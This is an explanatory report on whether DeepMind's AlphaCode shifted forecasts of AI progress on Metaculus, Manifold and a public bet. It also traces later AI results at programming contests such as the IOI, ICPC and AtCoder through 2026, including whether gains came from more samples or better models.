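Pfau had recently written a question on the subject for Metaculus, a website where users make forecasts. It appears to be *In 2025, will code generating AI have been pre-trained* (2022), which asks about pre-training "on a natural language corpus". When it closed to new forecasts in January 2024, the community prediction (an average that gives more weight to recent forecasts) was 73%, from 35 forecasters. Developers still use text for pre-training. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens from sources including web pages, books, news,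 academic papers and public GitHub code. With general models like this one, developers no longer have to choose between a language model and a code model.

### Changes of mind later in 2022

A search for Metaculus comments from February 2022 that mention AlphaCode found none. Forecasters there may still have considered it, but the search found no one explaining an update.

*Updating my AI timelines*, a post from December 2022, described a change of mind in detail but did not mention AlphaCode either. Earlier that year, its author had offered bets against people who expected powerful AI soon. The post gave a median date of about 2047 for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and called this a substantial move towards shorter timelines. Two of the reasons were that using ChatGPT had persuaded the author that long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier for language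 models than they had seemed, and that the author had newly appreciated how much companies might increase their spending.

The list was not meant to be complete, and another reason on it was that almost everyone else seemed to be shortening their timelines. AlphaCode could have influenced the list's author indirectly, through people who had updated on it in February. But the author, explaining publicly why they now expected powerful AI sooner, did not include AlphaCode, even though the journal version of the paper came out the same month as the list.

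## Did community forecasts shift afterwards, and how did they turn out?

Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) opened on 18 June 2021, before AlphaCode appeared. Forecasters predict when an AI will solve that share of coding problems on its first try. A sudden change in the median date just after 2 February 2022 would be the most direct sign that AlphaCode moved forecasts. Figures from 2025 are too late to show whether this happened, but they do show how slowly forecasts changed in response to later progress.

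In July 2025 the median forecast was 5 April 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 21 July 2025 to 12 November 2029. By October 2025, when Metaculus listed the question beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), the median had moved to 26 May 2027 and the early end of the range to 27 September 2025. Only one more person had made a forecast, for a total of 141. The early end was close to the current date both times, so the forecast was probably moving later because time had passed, while few people reconsidered it. Meanwhile, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at two of the best-known programming contests.

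The first-try requirement explains part of the lag. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for school students, lets each contestant submit up to 50 programs per problem. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports that a model called Ultra-CC earned 50.7% of the points on the 2025 IOI problems with one program per problem, and about 84% with 50. The gold-medal threshold was 73%, so a system can win gold and still fall far short of 80% on its first try.

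In the same tests, the language model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the olympiad-level problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, with one program per problem. Whether a score like that settles a forecasting question depends on which problems the question's rules name and whether anyone still reports scores for them.

Forecasters on Metaculus predicted the best top-1 score (the share of problems solved with one program per problem) on the easiest problems in APPS for each year from 2022 to 2025. In one year the median forecast was 11.9% and the result was 7.08%. In another, the median was 42.5% and the result was 54.5%. The lower result must be from the earlier year, because a record score cannot fall.

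Both forecasts look well off, in opposite directions, but the forecasters had allowed for such results. Both results fell just inside the middle half of the forecast, which ran from about 6.5% to 19.5% in the first case and from 32.9% to 54.6% in the second. Only six people forecast the lower result and seven the higher one, too few to represent a community's view.

A small version of AlphaCode had scored 14.36% on introductory problems, higher than the 7.08% here, but it could submit five programs chosen from 1,000 rather than just one. AlphaCode's main advance was generating many programs and choosing among them, so even a very impressed forecaster had little reason to raise a top-1 forecast.

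### Questions written after AlphaCode

In September 2022, Metaculus user qumeric (2022) posted *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, a question about the IOI. The displayed median from 41 forecasters was 28 November 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. That median is the last forecast before the question resolved, so it is a poor guide to what people expected in September 2022. It suggests that by early 2025 forecasters thought an AI had roughly even odds of winning gold by that summer's contest.

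On Manifold, people bet play money on *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, with a deadline of the start of 2026. The market's background section cites DeepMind's claim that AlphaCode matched the median competitor, then raises the question of when an AI will match the best ones. AlphaCode had given forecasters an obvious next milestone, though that doesn't show that anyone changed a forecast date because of it.

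The market's rules gave an AI the same time as a human contestant but unlimited computing power. They banned internet access and required that the problems come from the latest IOI and be absent from the training data. The market resolved YES, following Metaculus, after a trader pointed out that OpenAI's o3 model had reached gold level on the 2024 problems. OpenAI ran that test after the contest, so it is harder to rule out that the problems had leaked into the training data than it would be for a live run. The market would have resolved YES even without that result, because an OpenAI system reached gold level at IOI 2025, before the deadline.

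RyanBeck asked whether an AI would win a Codeforces contest in 2024. The 489 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and the question resolved No. But the 1% is a late figure, and a low forecast was easy to make by December, with little of the year left.

### A bet with an APPS condition

In April 2022, two months after AlphaCode's announcement, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought dangerously capable AI might be three to seven years away. Their post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones. They offered to bet that no more than one would occur by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. One milestone was a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, with one program per problem and every test passed. Others included a gold medal at the International Mathematical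 Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes.

Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against one person's $500 on 2026, and $500 against another person's $1,500 on 2030. They needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on the 2030 bet, which Barnett expected to lose. They were responding to a post that argued for short timelines. Its author replied that, in the future they had imagined when writing the post, only two of the seven milestones seemed likely: the APPS score, and a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

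Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, at least two years before the first deadline. They conceded the bet as a whole, so their concessions don't show whether any model had met the APPS condition. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave them an 8% chance in February 2025.

Barnett and another person had bet money on the pace of AI, with a condition about contest programming. Barnett later called almost all of the predictions badly reasoned. On APPS, Barnett wrote that the AlphaCode paper had shown that programs could pass the tests without being correct, and added, "I missed this at the time."

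A mathematics result had more effect on Barnett. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, forecasters in a 2021 competition expected the best score on MATH, a set of school contest problems, to be about 13% by June 2022. The actual score was 50%. Barnett then lowered the estimated chance of winning the bet to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. But Barnett's median date for general AI moved by only a few years, because Barnett had looked through the problems and found many easy.

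### Did AlphaCode move general-AI forecasts?

Metaculus also had a question about when the first general AI system would become publicly known, and its median fell steeply in early 2022. It had reached 2047 in October 2021. In one week in April 2022 it went from 2043 to 2039, and soon afterwards it was 2036. (The question's bar is fairly low, since a single system has to pass four tests that fall well short of doing all human work.)

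Those dates limit how much AlphaCode can explain. The median was still 2043 about two months after the announcement, so seven of the eleven years came off in April. AlphaCode could have contributed to the other four, but so could other events between October and April. The April drop could partly be a delayed reaction to AlphaCode, but several other systems had appeared by then. At the end of March, DeepMind published Chinchilla, which showed that language models improve a lot with more training data. Google's large language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 followed within days. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm.

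New forecasters can also move the median, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if nine people forecast 2035, 2038, 2040, 2042, 2043, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2070, the median is 2043. If three newcomers then forecast 2028, 2030 and 2032, it falls to 2041. The extra weight on recent forecasts makes this effect larger. The number of people forecasting the question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. By one user's rule of thumb, a question with *n* forecasters needs only about √*n* new forecasts to shift substantially, or about 17 when *n* is 298.

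Some readers of a later chart of general-AI forecasts thought the predicted dates had started getting earlier before AlphaCode. The dates moved later through 2021 and seem to have peaked around December before falling. One reader suggested the cause was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Others thought the data were too noisy to identify the month. Extrapolations from the chart evidently depend a great deal on the choice of line. Someone else fitted a line only to forecasts from 2022 onwards and found the expected date moving 16 years closer per year, which put general AI at 31 October 2023.

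Forecasts from the same people just before and just after 2 February would help isolate AlphaCode's effect, as would written reasons from the time. Chinchilla came almost eight weeks after AlphaCode, which is long enough to see an immediate reaction. If AlphaCode was the cause, forecasts about programming should have moved first and furthest, and those about robotics or image generation should have moved less. The fall in April fits a general reaction to language models much better than a reaction to AlphaCode.

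### Contest results after 2022

In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, built on its Gemini model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, almost twice as many as the original AlphaCode. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would rank at the 85th percentile of entrants, and it beat 99.5% of them in its best two contests.

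A Codeforces user called Chilli found the accounts that AlphaCode 2 had used and calculated a rating of about 1650, roughly 400 points above DeepMind's estimate of 1238 for the original AlphaCode. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. Chilli worried that test problems had leaked into the training data, but a member of the AlphaCode 2 team replied that the model had never seen the problems, their solutions or their tutorials. Chilli's calculation supports the ranking, but it can't show whether there was a leak because it assumes the submissions were valid.

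OpenAI's IOI results then improved from average to excellent within a year. Its 2024 system placed at the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That system relied partly on hand-written procedures for generating and choosing programs. Its successor, o3, passed the gold threshold on the same problems within the normal submission limit. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants.

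The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the main contest for university teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit at the 2025 World Finals. GPT-5 solved 11. An experimental model solved the last after nine submissions, and no human team managed it. Google's Gemini solved ten, also a gold-medal score. Willison (2025) adds that OpenAI's system could run its code during the contest but had no internet access.

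People still won one major contest in 2025. Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's system in the heuristic division of the World Tour Finals run by AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Entrants in that division try to get the best score on an open-ended task, while the algorithmic division has problems with exact solutions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both divisions a year later. Its system solved all five algorithmic problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that the company's systems could not have solved most of those problems six months earlier.

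At the IOI in August 2026, the best human contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 out of 600, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC on the same problems during the contest, under the same time and submission limits, and it scored 535.4. The organisers did not supervise this unofficial run, which used up to 760 NVIDIA chips. The Codeforces user who doubted in 2022 that 20 years would be enough for this kind of progress was wrong, as it took less than five.

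### More samples or better models?

Many readers in 2022 correctly expected mass sampling to give diminishing returns, but it was a mistake to treat those returns as a limit on AI in general. AlphaCode 2, which still generated up to a million programs per problem, solved 43% of its test problems, compared with the original's 25%. The original had gained an average of 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in samples, so an 18-point improvement through sampling alone would have taken more than 10,000 times as many programs.

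Ficek and colleagues' results for IOI 2025 separate the two effects more clearly. They trained a small model, Nano, on worked solutions to contest problems and then with reinforcement learning. The larger Ultra-CC's contest training included worked solutions but no reinforcement learning. Scores in the 200-program column use a model's best result on each part of a problem, as if it could submit all 200 programs.

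| Model | One program per problem | 200 programs per problem | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, before contest training | 21.7% | 45.3% | 3.1 points |
| Nano, after contest training | 48.5% | 76.8% | 3.7 points |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7% | 84.2% | 4.4 points |

A single program from the trained Nano earned more points than 200 from the untrained one. Both versions reason before answering, so the difference comes from further training on contest problems. The forum writer who reviewed AlphaCode in 2022 had said it would be frightening if each doubling of samples began to add 10 or 20 percentage points. These models all gain less than five points per doubling, but they need far fewer doublings because their first attempts are much better. IOI scores include partial credit, so they are not directly comparable with AlphaCode's.

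Large-scale sampling has survived, but with fewer, much longer attempts. In its live run at IOI 2026, Ultra-CC generated up to 1,800 programs per problem over five rounds and submitted ten in each round. For the last round it wrote its own test inputs and ran the candidates on them, much as AlphaCode did. Its answers on IOI 2025 had averaged about 84,000 tokens, mostly reasoning. At that length, 1,800 answers would total about 150 million tokens, the same as a million AlphaCode programs of 150 tokens each.

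Ultra-CC also learns from its failures during the contest, which AlphaCode could not do. After each round, it receives its scores and some of its earlier programs and uses them to write the next batch. On IOI 2025, its score rose from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five, though part of the gain comes from having more attempts.

Additional rounds still bring diminishing returns. On the ICPC 2025 problems, where the judge reports only whether a program is right or wrong, Ultra-CC solved 9.0 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, and three more rounds added nothing. Ficek and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 programs instead of the usual 200 for the last round at IOI 2026. The live score of 535.4 was about 14 points above the average of five later runs with the standard method, but one of those runs scored 545.8, so the extra programs may not have made much difference.
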